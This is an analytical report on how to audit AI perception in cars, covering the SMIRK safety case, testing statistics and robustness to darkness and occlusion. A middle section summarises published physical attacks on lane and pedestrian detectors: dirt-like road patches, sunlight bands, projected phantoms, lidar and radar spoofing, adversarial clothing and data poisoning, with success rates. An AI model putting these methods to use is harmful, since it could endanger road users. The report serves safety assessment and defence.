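The most complete public example is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, its data and the safety case for its learned component. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building the safety argument in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence, even for a system this simple.

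SMIRK works only on a simple country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, called a safety cage, then compares the object with the training data and rejects it if it is too different. If the object passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

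The safety cage is there because the team judged that a driver can usually make up for a missed pedestrian but not for false braking. Their limits for errors, and the results on images that played no part in the training, were these:

| Limit | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct detections within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
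| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most 3% of five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Engineers who had not developed the model ran these tests, and the team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. However, the paper is inconsistent about the last requirement. The written version allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences, but the team applied a limit of 3 per cent to the results, and the complete system meets only the 3 per cent limit.

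The safety cage removes false detections as intended, but it also rejects correct detections of pedestrians. It raises the number of missed detections from 165 to 2,927 within 50 metres of the car and adds none beyond that distance.

The test images contain three figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. His miss rate rises from 0.1 to 3.8 per cent, while the businesswoman's stays at about 0.1. The figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the cage probably treats his work clothes as unfamiliar. His average precision, a popular summary score for detectors, falls only from 0.995 to 0.974. Within 80 metres, results are much worse for the worker than for the child, though Borg and colleagues single out the child as the weakest group, mainly because of misses at long range.

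The average also hides how often the detector misses partly visible pedestrians. SMIRK with its cage misses the pedestrian in 22 per cent of the images where a person is entering or leaving the picture. These images make up only half a per cent of the total, so even if the detector had missed all of them, its recall over the whole test set would have fallen by less than half a percentage point.

An image error doesn't always lead to a driving error. In most of the remaining false detections, the network detected a distant child but drew a box of the wrong size. The overlap rule counts these detections as false, although braking for the child would be right. The team therefore had to explain repeatedly, even within the project, how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive.

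The team also tested SMIRK in 25 driving scenes with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, the car had slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian was running towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before impact.

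Both collisions counted as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. The US braking standard would count both as failures. The faster collision also needs an explanation, because the brakes assumed in the first section would have slowed the car to about 8.5 metres per second before impact.

The construction worker appears in four of the 25 scenes, and the team repeated each scene with small random changes. SMIRK braked every time, but eight successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in three. The cage never rechecks an object it has rejected, so a single bad image can cancel the braking.

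Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their simulation. It contains only scripted objects, so the network encountered hardly any of the bins, bushes and shadows that cause false detections in real traffic. All pedestrians returned the same radar signal. The safety case also excludes attacks, and people sitting or lying on the road. The team state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Still, few outsiders will see a carmaker's safety case in this much detail, and without it nobody outside the project could have noticed the construction worker.

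### Thirty million hours

How much testing would be enough for a driverless car? If failures happen at random at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $N$ hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

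To show a failure rate below one in ten million hours, the EU's example figure for deaths, a manufacturer needs about 30 million hours of driving without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 34 years to do this. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours. Even a car three times as safe as the target has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in the first 30 million hours.

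The same rule also works when counting separate trials instead of hours. If all 60 heat maps checked for a sign class look fine, up to 5 per cent of the others could still be wrong. SMIRK never braked for a cube, cone or similar shape in 26 runs, but it could still brake falsely in up to about one run in nine.

However, $N$ has to count independent trials, and images from a video are not independent. The roughly 200,000 pedestrian images in the SMIRK test come from 1,848 walks by three figures, so they provide good evidence about those three figures but very little about pedestrians in general.

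Breaking results down by condition increases the number of road users an audit must cover. Suppose an auditor wants to know the miss rate for each of the 324 combinations of three distances, three degrees of occlusion, four classes of road user, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent in each combination takes 300 different road users without a miss, or 97,200 altogether.

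Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that when a manufacturer retrains a network, even just to fine-tune it, earlier proofs and validations become obsolete. On a strict reading, the 34 years start again with each such update.

### What simulation and staged scenes can replace

Engineers can avoid most of those hours by testing the dangerous moments directly. If scene $i$ occurs $f_i$ times an hour and the car fails in it with probability $p_i$, the total failure rate is

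$$\lambda = \sum_i f_i \, p_i.$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once in 1,000 hours. If the car fails in one such scene out of 10,000, this scene contributes one failure in ten million hours. Demonstrating the 1-in-10,000 failure rate takes 30,000 successful runs, which is easy in a simulator but impractical on a track with a dummy. This requires far less testing than ordinary driving would, but it depends on knowing how often each scene occurs and on including every scene that matters, since more runs of the listed scenes can't make up for a missing one.

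*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake meant to back up an automated vehicle's main driving system. In simulated trials in which the vehicle ahead brakes, it missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. When something crossed the car's path, it braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable cases, or 76 per cent. The paper defends this lower success rate by arguing that the main system should deal first with anything that stays visible for longer. This division of work is reasonable, but an auditor would then have to test both systems together.

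The same study provides little evidence on false braking. Only 18 of the trials with a braking vehicle ahead were harmless situations that required no emergency braking, and the system braked in 4 of them. The true rate of false braking could be anywhere from 6 to 48 per cent. The paper notes that the sample is small, which is understandable because tests of emergency braking naturally focus on emergencies.

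Real crashes are another source of scenes. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) uses a German database of injury crashes around Hannover and Dresden, which records the vehicles' paths and more than 2,500 details of each crash. Many of these crashes can be simulated with a different braking system in the car. The resulting scenes are more realistic than ones an engineer would invent, but a crash database contains no uneventful journeys, so it can't be used to check whether a system brakes needlessly for shadows. The crashes also involve human drivers, and a driverless car may crash in different situations.

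A simulator can have errors that more runs won't reveal. If simulated pedestrians stand out from the background more clearly than real ones, every run repeats the error. Ullrich and colleagues see simulation as a safe way to generate data on hazardous situations, but want developers to return to the real world in steps, correcting both the simulator and the driving system as they go.

The UN's assessment method for automated driving combines several kinds of evidence for this reason. *D6.3 Lessons learned and policy recommendations* (Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues, 2025), a report from the EU research project AITHENA, describes what each contributes. Simulation covers scenes that are rare or expensive to stage, but needs independent checks against reality. Track tests put a real vehicle into a few critical situations. Road tests expose it to other drivers and to the signs and traffic laws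 of different countries. Monitoring after sale can reveal problems that take time to develop, such as ageing sensors.

Auditors need track tests for collision avoidance because tyres, brakes and radar reflections are hard to simulate well. For lane keeping, tests on ordinary roads are more useful because those roads already have worn paint and old roadworks markings. Auditors can test a road user detector on recorded road images without putting anyone at risk, but someone has to label every person in the images, including those the detector missed.

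Auditors also need a common format for all this evidence. In a report from the French project PRISSMA, Marliere, Habib and colleagues discuss what information manufacturers of AI-based vehicles should give auditors about development and testing. Germany's BSI published a draft audit framework for AI systems in July 2026 and invited comments until the end of August, according to *A5* (2026), a summary by the consultancy usd. The framework is for providers and operators of all kinds of AI, so someone will presumably still have to set pass criteria for cars.

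### The hardest function to audit

Lane keeping is the easiest of the three functions to audit. It works continuously, so every kilometre is a trial, and the result is a distance that anyone can measure. To show fewer than one unintended lane departure in 10,000 kilometres, a manufacturer needs 30,000 kilometres without one, which a car on a motorway covers in about 300 hours. Testing for the rare fatal departure still requires the 30 million hours, but with a driver at the wheel, the system does not have to prevent it alone.

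Road user detection is harder to audit than lane detection because pedestrians vary far more than painted lines do. Lane lines are also in view nearly all the time, while a child who runs out from behind a van is in view for a second or two, perhaps once in years of driving. Auditing road user detection therefore requires much more data, broken down much more finely.

Collision avoidance is the hardest to audit, at least in a driverless car. Alagarswamy and colleagues gave it the same rating for audit effort as road user detection, but its audit includes the detector's. The auditor must also examine how the car responds to objects that belong to no class, such as an overturned truck, and whether it brakes early and hard enough. Missed emergencies are so rare that engineers have to stage them, while false activations show up only in long stretches of normal traffic, so the audit needs both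 kinds of test.

In an ordinary car with AEB, the auditor can concentrate on false activations, using data from cars already on the road if they record every time the system brakes. For a driverless car, the manufacturer needs evidence on both false and missed activations, and needs most of it before the car carries any passengers.

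## How exposed is each function to attack?

Test driving measures how often a function fails by chance. If lane keeping fails only under one particular pattern of light, a car might drive for years without meeting it. But someone who knows the pattern can recreate it on a bend, where lane keeping may then fail every sunny morning. An examiner therefore has to judge separately how feasible it is for an attacker to make the AI component fail.

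### What an attacker needs

The scene itself is usually the easiest thing to manipulate. A sticker, a printed pattern or a strip of light can mislead a camera that is working correctly. Interfering with a sensor takes more equipment, such as a laser that sends false pulses to a lidar or a transmitter that imitates radar echoes. An attacker can also poison the training data, which is more likely when developers use data or pretrained models from outside sources, according to BSI. A backdoor planted this way is hard to find in testing.

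These methods differ greatly in how many cars they affect. Suppose 5,000 cars a day pass a manipulated stretch of road, and 1 per cent of them run the vulnerable software with the function switched on. The light is right for a fifth of the traffic, and the attack works nine times out of ten. It then affects

$$5{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 9$$

cars a day, even when the attacker is at home. (These figures are invented.) Someone with a laser has to aim at one car at a time. A poisoned model reaches every car in the fleet, but the attacker first needs access to the data of the manufacturer or a supplier.

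The error also has to last long enough to move the car out of its lane. Software limits how fast the steering angle can change, so at 72 km/h a false lane in a single image shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, as Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Dirty Road Can Attack*. The attack must therefore work in one image after another, while the car's turning changes the view.

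### False lines on the road

In 2019, a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent got Tesla's Autopilot to follow white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines. Sato and colleagues object that lane centring is not meant for such roads, so they wanted to attack a system on roads with proper markings.

Researchers designed road patches patterned to look like dirt that leave the real lane lines visible. They targeted openpilot, Comma.ai's driver assistance software, and assumed that the attacker knows it in full detail. They calculated how the car would respond in 80 scenes from recorded drives. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time. At least 97.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded, after 0.9 seconds on average.

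A reaction time of 2.5 seconds is rather long. Disengaged drivers in the 2018 lane-centring assessment reacted much faster, but they were responding to a warning. Drivers here would probably have had no warning, because the lane departure warning relies on the same lane detector as the steering.

The team also tested a Toyota Camry on a dead-end road at 45 km/h. They fed the lane errors from their simulation into the software at the lane detector's output, rather than putting a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the errors and in none of the ten runs without them. The collision warning came on in five runs, on average less than half a second before impact, and AEB never braked.

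This is good evidence that the car's other safety features can fail to stop it from following a false lane, but it doesn't show that a patch on real asphalt would produce the false lane. Cardboard reflects radar poorly, so AEB might have performed better if the obstacle had been a truck.

The 2026 version of *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a newer attack that uses sunlight instead of paint or patches. Sunlight falls through openings in a canopy on private land and casts bright bands on the road, which the software mistakes for lane lines. In simulations with openpilot, the longest bands succeeded 93.33 per cent of the time on average, which would be 14 out of 15 combinations of scenario and speed. A single band was never enough, because the software went back to the real markings or the kerb.

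On a closed site, a Honda Civic running openpilot followed such bands into a cardboard barrier. The set-up cost less than $250. The paper describes only one collision and gives no success rate for the real car. The marked lane was 1.6 metres wide, narrower than the Civic, so the test did not include a normal lane that the software could have followed instead of the bands.

The researchers also showed people videos of driving and asked them to report anything unusual. In clear weather, 80 per cent failed to report the bands, while 86 per cent reported nothing in the videos without bands. The bands are evidently hard to spot, but a driver who misses them can still notice that the car is steering the wrong way.

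Comparing each detected lane with the lanes in previous images kept the software from accepting the false lane in 58.5 to 68 per cent of cases. Simple image filters did worse in the earlier study, where none of the five tested stopped the road patches without also making the car leave its lane in normal driving.

### Phantoms and false echoes

An attacker can try to make collision avoidance brake for nothing or miss a real obstacle. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues (2020) made a Tesla Model X brake by projecting a picture of a pedestrian onto the road. The Tesla also stopped for a road sign that appeared for a fraction of a second in a digital billboard advertisement. *Towards Secure AI Systems*, a BSI presentation (von Twickel, 2023), uses this work as its example of a vulnerability in automated driving.

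These tests involved a production car, so they are stronger evidence than most laboratory attacks. They show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed on cars in general. A projected pedestrian has no depth and returns no radar echo of its own, so a car that checks its camera against radar or lidar could ignore it.

That defence is weaker if the attacker can also deceive the second sensor. *MadRadar* (2023) describes a prototype transmitter that can add, remove or move objects in a car radar's data without advance knowledge of the radar's settings. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2025), researchers used a laser to make an obstacle disappear from the lidar data of a vehicle driving at 60 km/h. They report a success rate of at least 96 per cent up to the point where the vehicle would have had to brake.

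However, the attacker has to find and track a small sensor on a moving vehicle with the laser, which takes far more skill than hanging up a canopy.

### Patterns that hide people

In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Xu and colleagues (2020) printed a pattern on a T-shirt and filmed people wearing it. The detector YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 57 per cent of the images. YOLOv2 is an old, general-purpose network, so the figure may be quite different for a detector used in production cars.

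Pedestrians also have no obvious reason to want to be invisible to cars, so an attacker would more plausibly put such a pattern on an obstacle or a parked vehicle.

Whether a 57 per cent miss rate is enough to cause a crash depends on how the car uses the detections. Suppose the camera has the pedestrian in view for two seconds at ten images a second, and misses are independent from one image to the next. The car then fails to brake in about one in 76,000 encounters if a single detection triggers the brakes, but in 86 per cent of encounters if the software requires five detections in a row.

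The persistence rule from the first section, which protects a car from brief false detections, therefore makes it much easier to hide a person. Real images are not independent, and real tracking software is more sophisticated than either rule, but an attack's success rate per image is still hard to interpret without knowing how many detections the car requires.

Some disturbances can occur without an attacker. *PaniCar* (2025) examines how emergency vehicle lighting affects the perception of driver assistance systems. In the fatal Comma.ai crash in Louisiana, the police car had its emergency lights on, though nobody has established that they played a part.

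### Does a fooled detector mean a crash?

Many attacks work well on a detector but have no effect on a car. The digital attack in the 2023 trial audit, for example, was tried only on a classifier. This is the main objection to rating a function by laboratory results. Much of the evidence for it comes from a group at the University of California, Irvine, some of whose members also developed the road patches.

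Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five combinations of a detector and a published method for hiding stop signs. They filmed the altered signs on a real road and measured how often each detector found them at various distances. They then used these detection rates in a simulated car. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71 per cent against its detector. They ran each combination ten times at each of three speeds, and the car never crossed the stop line.

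Even the 71 per cent figure is misleading, because it averages nine distance bands between 4 and 45 metres, and in the five farthest bands this detector found no stop signs, even unaltered ones. Averaged the same way, the miss rate for unaltered signs was 66 per cent, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

The group later tested attacks on real cars, using four models from best-selling brands in the United States (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. But some attacks worked every time on a particular car's system, so the average understates the risk when an attacker knows which model is vulnerable.

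One likely reason for the low success rate is that once the software in these cars has recognised a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the software could recognise it, but may need to succeed only once to plant a false sign.

Applying this result to road user detection would be risky. Pedestrians move, so the software can't store a pedestrian's position until the car has driven past, as it can with a stop sign. If it waits for several detections before braking, hiding a pedestrian may be easier than hiding a sign.

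Wang and colleagues also addressed the objection directly in their 2023 study. They redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and the rest of its software, and the rate of stop-line violations rose from zero to about 70%. The redesign also improved attacks on other types of object. Some of the original attacks may have failed because their designers had optimised them only for the detector, not because the car had a reliable defence.

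An error that looks minor at the detector can also cause a serious planning failure. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) tested two planners in simulated city and motorway scenes. For both, it found object lists that score very well on the usual measures of perception quality but still make the planner fail. In *EMPERROR* (2024), errors no larger than those of a real detector led to failures such as unwarranted acceleration.

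A roadside attacker would find these failures hard to reproduce. In both studies, the researchers chose the perception errors directly, without having to produce them through a camera. The errors Sadeghi and colleagues found were also isolated, so a slightly different error would probably have done no harm.

A detector's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the car will crash. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for tests on real hardware in which the car responds to the attack.

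### Do the 2023 ratings hold up?

Alagarswamy and colleagues rated attacks on lane keeping as "simple" and attacks on the other two functions as "medium". The experiments only roughly support this ranking for driver assistance.

| | Lane keeping | Collision avoidance | Road user detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach | The road surface or land beside it | A place near the road for a projector, screen, laser or transmitter | The surface of a person or object |
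| Cars affected | Passing cars with the vulnerable software | Many with a screen, one at a time with a laser | Cars that meet the person or object |
| How long the error must last | About a second | Briefly for false braking, the whole approach for a missed obstacle | Most of the approach |
| Physical test on a moving car | Tesla followed stickers, openpilot followed light | Tesla braked for phantoms, laser hid an obstacle from lidar | None in the experiments above |

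"Simple" is a reasonable rating for camera-based lane keeping, because the attacker needs no electronics and doesn't have to be there when the car arrives. But the success rates all come from openpilot, which Sato and colleagues chose because it was the only production lane centring system they knew of with public code. Other systems may be harder to attack, or researchers may have had less opportunity to try.

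The rating is less convincing for automated driving. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* covers only Levels 1 and 2, and predicts that the detailed maps used at higher levels will make such crashes less likely. A map that shows the real lane can help the software reject a false one.

Collision avoidance needs more than one rating. False braking can be almost as easy to cause as a lane error, so "medium" is probably too low for an ordinary car with AEB, where false activations are the greater concern. Hiding an obstacle takes more skill, and "medium" seems about right for a driverless car, at least until the laser equipment becomes easier to use.

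A "medium" rating is also plausible for road user detection, though the evidence is limited. Printed patterns can fool a detector, but the experiments here don't establish how often they would make a production car hit someone.

The three functions differ little in their exposure to data poisoning, because someone who can alter a company's training data could attack a pedestrian detector in much the same way as a lane detector.

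### What the cybersecurity rules leave out

Engineers who follow ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, identify how an attacker could cause harm and rate the damage and feasibility of each attack. They combine the two ratings into a risk value and decide how to address the risk. In one method from the standard, they rate feasibility by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires, so a low total means the attack is easy.

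Take the road patches. Suppose an expert (6 points) needs up to a month (4), has a moderate opportunity (4) and uses standard equipment (0) against software with public code (0). The total is 14, which makes the feasibility medium. If the code were confidential, another 7 points would make it low. If somebody published the complete attack, a merely proficient person (3) might prepare it within a week (1), and the total would be 8, which is high. (The choice of points for the patches is illustrative.)

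The method accounts for public code and published attacks, but it has no points for how often the attack works or whether the error lasts long enough to move the car. Stickers that never made a simulated car miss a stop line could therefore get the same feasibility rating as patches that pushed one out of its lane. For learned models, engineers would have to add evidence of both themselves.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval. Von Twickel describes it as focused on organisational processes, with manufacturers required to have a management system for finding and handling cyber risks. According to Audi's *Automotive Security* (2025), the system must be recertified every three years and audited every year. After production starts, Audi monitors cars on the road and issues software updates if necessary.

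The regulation's list of threats mostly covers servers, communication links, software updates and data in the vehicle. Manufacturers must also consider other relevant risks, so they can't dismiss manipulated roads just because they aren't listed, but the regulation contains no test for them.

Monitoring may also miss attacks that mislead the camera. A break-in to the car's computers can leave suspicious messages in a log. But if an attacker uses a strip of sunlight to steer the car off the road, the log may show only that the camera and steering motor were working. Investigators would need the camera images to discover what happened.

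Alagarswamy and colleagues found no AI-specific guidance in either the standard or the regulation. The division between safety and security standards adds to the problem. If a canopy casts a misleading band of light by accident, engineers should treat it as a design limitation under ISO 21448, but if someone put the canopy there to mislead the car, it is a cybersecurity matter. The car makes the same mistake in both cases, so the safety and security teams need to share their results.

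The EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the JRC had already recommended broader checks in 2021. Their joint report, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, by Dede, Hamon and colleagues, calls for manufacturers to test models and data throughout their life and to include suppliers of ready-trained models. At the time, they knew of such attacks only from theory and controlled experiments, but they warned that this could change quickly as automation spreads.

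GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), an industry proposal, would have examiners certify a car's AI component separately. They would examine the model, the software directly before and after it, and the mechanism for updates and retraining. This could make tampering harder, including some forms of poisoning. Examiners would still have to test the component in the car to judge whether a false lane detection would affect the steering.

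## How well does each function cope with new conditions?

Darkness, snow or a road worker's reflective jacket can cause camera perception to fail. A pattern planted by an attacker can too, but drivers encounter such patterns far less often.

### Why accuracy falls

A network learns whatever patterns separate pedestrians from the background in its training images, and some of those patterns hold only in the conditions under which the images were taken. If most of the images show pedestrians in daylight, the network may learn to rely on the contrast between clothes and pavement, which largely disappears at night.

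A single test score can hide this because it is an average over conditions:

$$M = \sum_c w_c \, m_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the share of test pedestrians in condition $c$ and $m_c$ the miss rate there. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. According to a later version of the study, the detectors missed on average 18.8 per cent of adults by day and 37.7 per cent at night. The overall figure was 23.8 per cent, because only about a quarter of the adults were in night images. A car that drove only at night would have the 37.7 per cent.

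The miss rate is unknown for any condition missing from the test set. Li and colleagues could not test snow or fog because their data sets contained too few examples, and they could identify only 277 images as rainy.

New conditions cause errors in three ways:

- **Degraded input.** Rain, glare or darkness removes information from the image. In the trial audit, simulated heavy rain lowered the sign classifier's accuracy to 79 per cent.
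- **Unfamiliar objects.** The image is clear, but it shows something that was rare or absent in training, such as an unusual vehicle.
- **Familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements.** The network has seen thousands of trucks, but none lying on its side across a motorway.

Degraded input and unfamiliar objects need different remedies. Better headlights or a radar can help with the first, but they don't train a network to recognize an overturned truck.

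### Braking for pedestrians at night

Crash statistics first showed how much AEB depends on light. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that cars with pedestrian AEB had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it. For crashes with injuries, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) gives the study's reductions as 32 per cent in daylight and 33 per cent under artificial lighting, with no difference on dark roads without street lights. There was also no difference at 80 km/h and above.

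Those cars are now several years old. The American motoring association AAA has since repeated a night test from 2019, using matching procedures (*Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation*, 2025). A robotic adult dummy crossed in front of cars travelling at 40 km/h on a closed course. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the cars tested in 2019 never avoided the dummy at night, while those tested in 2025 avoided it 60 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement, but ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds* puts the sample at four sedans, so the average could come from two cars that nearly always stopped and two that seldom did.

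AAA also dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that roadside workers wear. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

A more detailed experiment suggests why. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road. They varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in black with a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips placed to show how a body moves. The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2 per cent of trials. The other two cars did much worse:

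| | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that ended in a collision | 84% | 88% |
| Speed reduction, black clothes, low beams, no street lighting | None | 30% |
| The same with high beams | 40% | 68% |
| Speed reduction with reflective strips | None | None |

High beams cut the Mazda's impact speed from about 28 to 13 km/h when the mannequin wore black, so light clearly matters. But neither car slowed at all for the reflective strips, which send much more light back to the camera, so darkness is not the whole problem. A human can easily recognise a person who appears as a few bright stripes, but the detector's training data probably contains nothing similar. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms too brittle.

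The result also supports a warning in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that manufacturers could tune a system to standard test targets while it still fails on pedestrians in different clothing. People in reflective clothing often work in the road.

The Forester's success is harder to explain. AAA's *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024) lists two cameras for another Subaru, the Outback, and one camera and a radar for the Nissan and Jeep in the same test. Two cameras can measure the distance to an object before any software has recognised it, which may partly explain the Forester's success, but three models are too few to tell.

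Manufacturers now have a commercial reason to improve. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* explains that its pedestrian ratings now emphasise night performance. By March 2026, 45 models had won IIHS's highest award, which requires a good pedestrian rating (IIHS (2026)). But NHTSA's tests of 2025 models still found problems in low light, so a good rating is not yet typical of the market.

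### Higher speeds and motorcycles

A faster car must recognise obstacles from farther away, where they appear smaller in the camera image. By the braking figures in the first section, a car needs 20 metres to stop from 56 km/h and 45 metres from 89 km/h. At the higher speed, the software must therefore recognise an obstacle when it appears less than half as tall as it would at the lower speed's stopping distance.

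The tests in AAA's 2024 report show the effect. Three older SUVs, from 2017 and 2018, and their 2024 successors approached a stationary dummy car:

| Speed | Older models: collisions avoided | 2024 models: collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 19 km/h | 73% | 100% |
| 40 km/h | 47% | 100% |
| 56 km/h | 33% | 100% |

AAA then ran faster tests on the four vehicles that had avoided the dummy at lower speeds. Three avoided it at 72 km/h, but none of those three did at 89 km/h, where each run ended in an impact or the testers had to abort it. The results up to 56 km/h did not reveal this limit.

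IIHS had the same problem with its own test, which used a car as the target at 20 and 40 km/h. By the end of 2022, every vehicle was earning the top rating. But IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* describes an experiment that tested five of these vehicles with other targets too. The vehicles gave a warning in about nine out of ten approaches to the standard dummy car. They did so in fewer than eight in ten approaches to a school bus, a fire truck and two kinds of trailer, and in about seven in ten approaches to motorcycles, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

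Motorcycles are hard to detect partly because they are narrow and look small in the image. A fire truck is bigger than a car and should be easier to see, so failures to detect one suggest that the problem is unfamiliarity. The researchers likewise suspect that the dimensions of large vehicles cause the algorithms to make errors.

The replacement test is run at 50, 60 and 70 km/h and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer, although cars only have to warn the driver about the trailer. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles were rated good or acceptable, compared with three of the first ten a year earlier. More than 77 per cent of 2026 models have one of those ratings.

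In the 2025 results, every system rated acceptable still hit the motorcycle when approaching at 70 km/h, in some cases at more than 40 km/h. All the vehicles rated poor hit it even when approaching at 50 km/h if it stood in the middle of the lane.

### Missing paint and misleading paint

The IIHS and AAA tests above measure braking, not steering. The conditions that are dangerous for lane keeping depend on how the software fits its curve.

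Suppose the software finds $n$ points on a lane line, each with a random sideways error of about $\sigma$, and fits a straight line to them. The typical error in the car's estimated heading is then

$$\text{heading error} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}\; s_x},$$

where $s_x$ measures how widely the points are spread along the road. Take an error of 5 centimetres per point. With 41 points spread over 40 metres of fresh paint, the heading is accurate to about 0.04 degrees. With six points on a five-metre patch of worn paint, the error is about 0.7 degrees, enough to take the car over the line within a few seconds. (These figures are invented.)

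Lane-keeping software can calculate its uncertainty while driving. When paint wears away or snow covers it, the uncertainty grows, and the function can switch off or ask the driver to take over before the car has drifted far. Manufacturers can set a strict limit on uncertainty and accept more interruptions.

Roadworks are more dangerous because they often have too many lane markings. In Germany, temporary yellow lines override the white ones, which usually stay on the road. Both sets may be crisp and continuous, so the formula gives a very small error for either, even if one leads into a barrier. Removed lines can cause a similar mistake because the marks they leave may shine in low sun or on wet asphalt. Snow can also cause it if traffic has cleared two dark tracks with sharp edges that don't follow the lane.

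Lane markings differ between countries in meaning as well as appearance. On American roads, yellow lines separate traffic travelling in opposite directions. A network trained mostly on those roads could correctly detect the yellow temporary lines in a German roadworks zone but misinterpret them.

Comparing the detected lane with those in previous images caught most of the false lanes in the sunlight attack on openpilot, but it would probably help less in roadworks, which can stretch for kilometres. After the first few hundred metres, the lanes detected in previous images would follow the same wrong line. A detailed map may not help either, because it can be out of date where roadworks have moved the lanes.

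### Small, half-hidden and unusual pedestrians

A pedestrian's height in the image is

$$h = \frac{f H}{Z},$$

where $H$ is the person's real height, $Z$ the distance and $f$ a constant of the camera. With $f$ at 2,000 pixels, an adult of 1.8 metres is 60 pixels tall at 60 metres. A child of 1.1 metres reaches that size only at 37 metres. If a detector needs 60 pixels, a car at 50 km/h detects the child 1.7 seconds later than the adult. (The pixel values are invented.)

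Many published results leave out the hardest cases. Li and colleagues counted only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) set the minimum at 60 pixels but included people with hidden body parts. It examined about 195,000 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities, again with eight detectors.

The best of these detectors, Cascade R-CNN, missed 8.1 per cent of pedestrians at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Its miss rate was 9.6 percentage points higher when a person's right knee was hidden than when it was visible. For a hidden wrist, the difference was 5.2 points. The detectors in general missed pedestrians more often when their legs were hidden than when their head or upper body was. The hidden knee itself may not cause the misses, because something that hides a knee usually hides much else, but a person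 stepping out from behind a parked car is hidden in this way.

The detectors also did worse with people seen from the side, as people crossing the road usually are, and with people whose legs were together. The team tested the detectors on the data set's training images as well as its validation images, so any detector that had already trained on some of them would look better here than on new streets.

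### Differences by age and skin tone

The best-supported difference between groups is that detectors miss more children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found it in older kinds of software. In the later version of their study, Li and colleagues found it for all eight detectors, four of them built for objects of every kind and four specialised in pedestrians. These are average miss rates for each group of four, calculated from their results:

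| | General detectors, day | General detectors, night | Specialised detectors, day | Specialised detectors, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 8% | 13% | 29% | 63% |
| Children | 33% | 46% | 49% | 80% |
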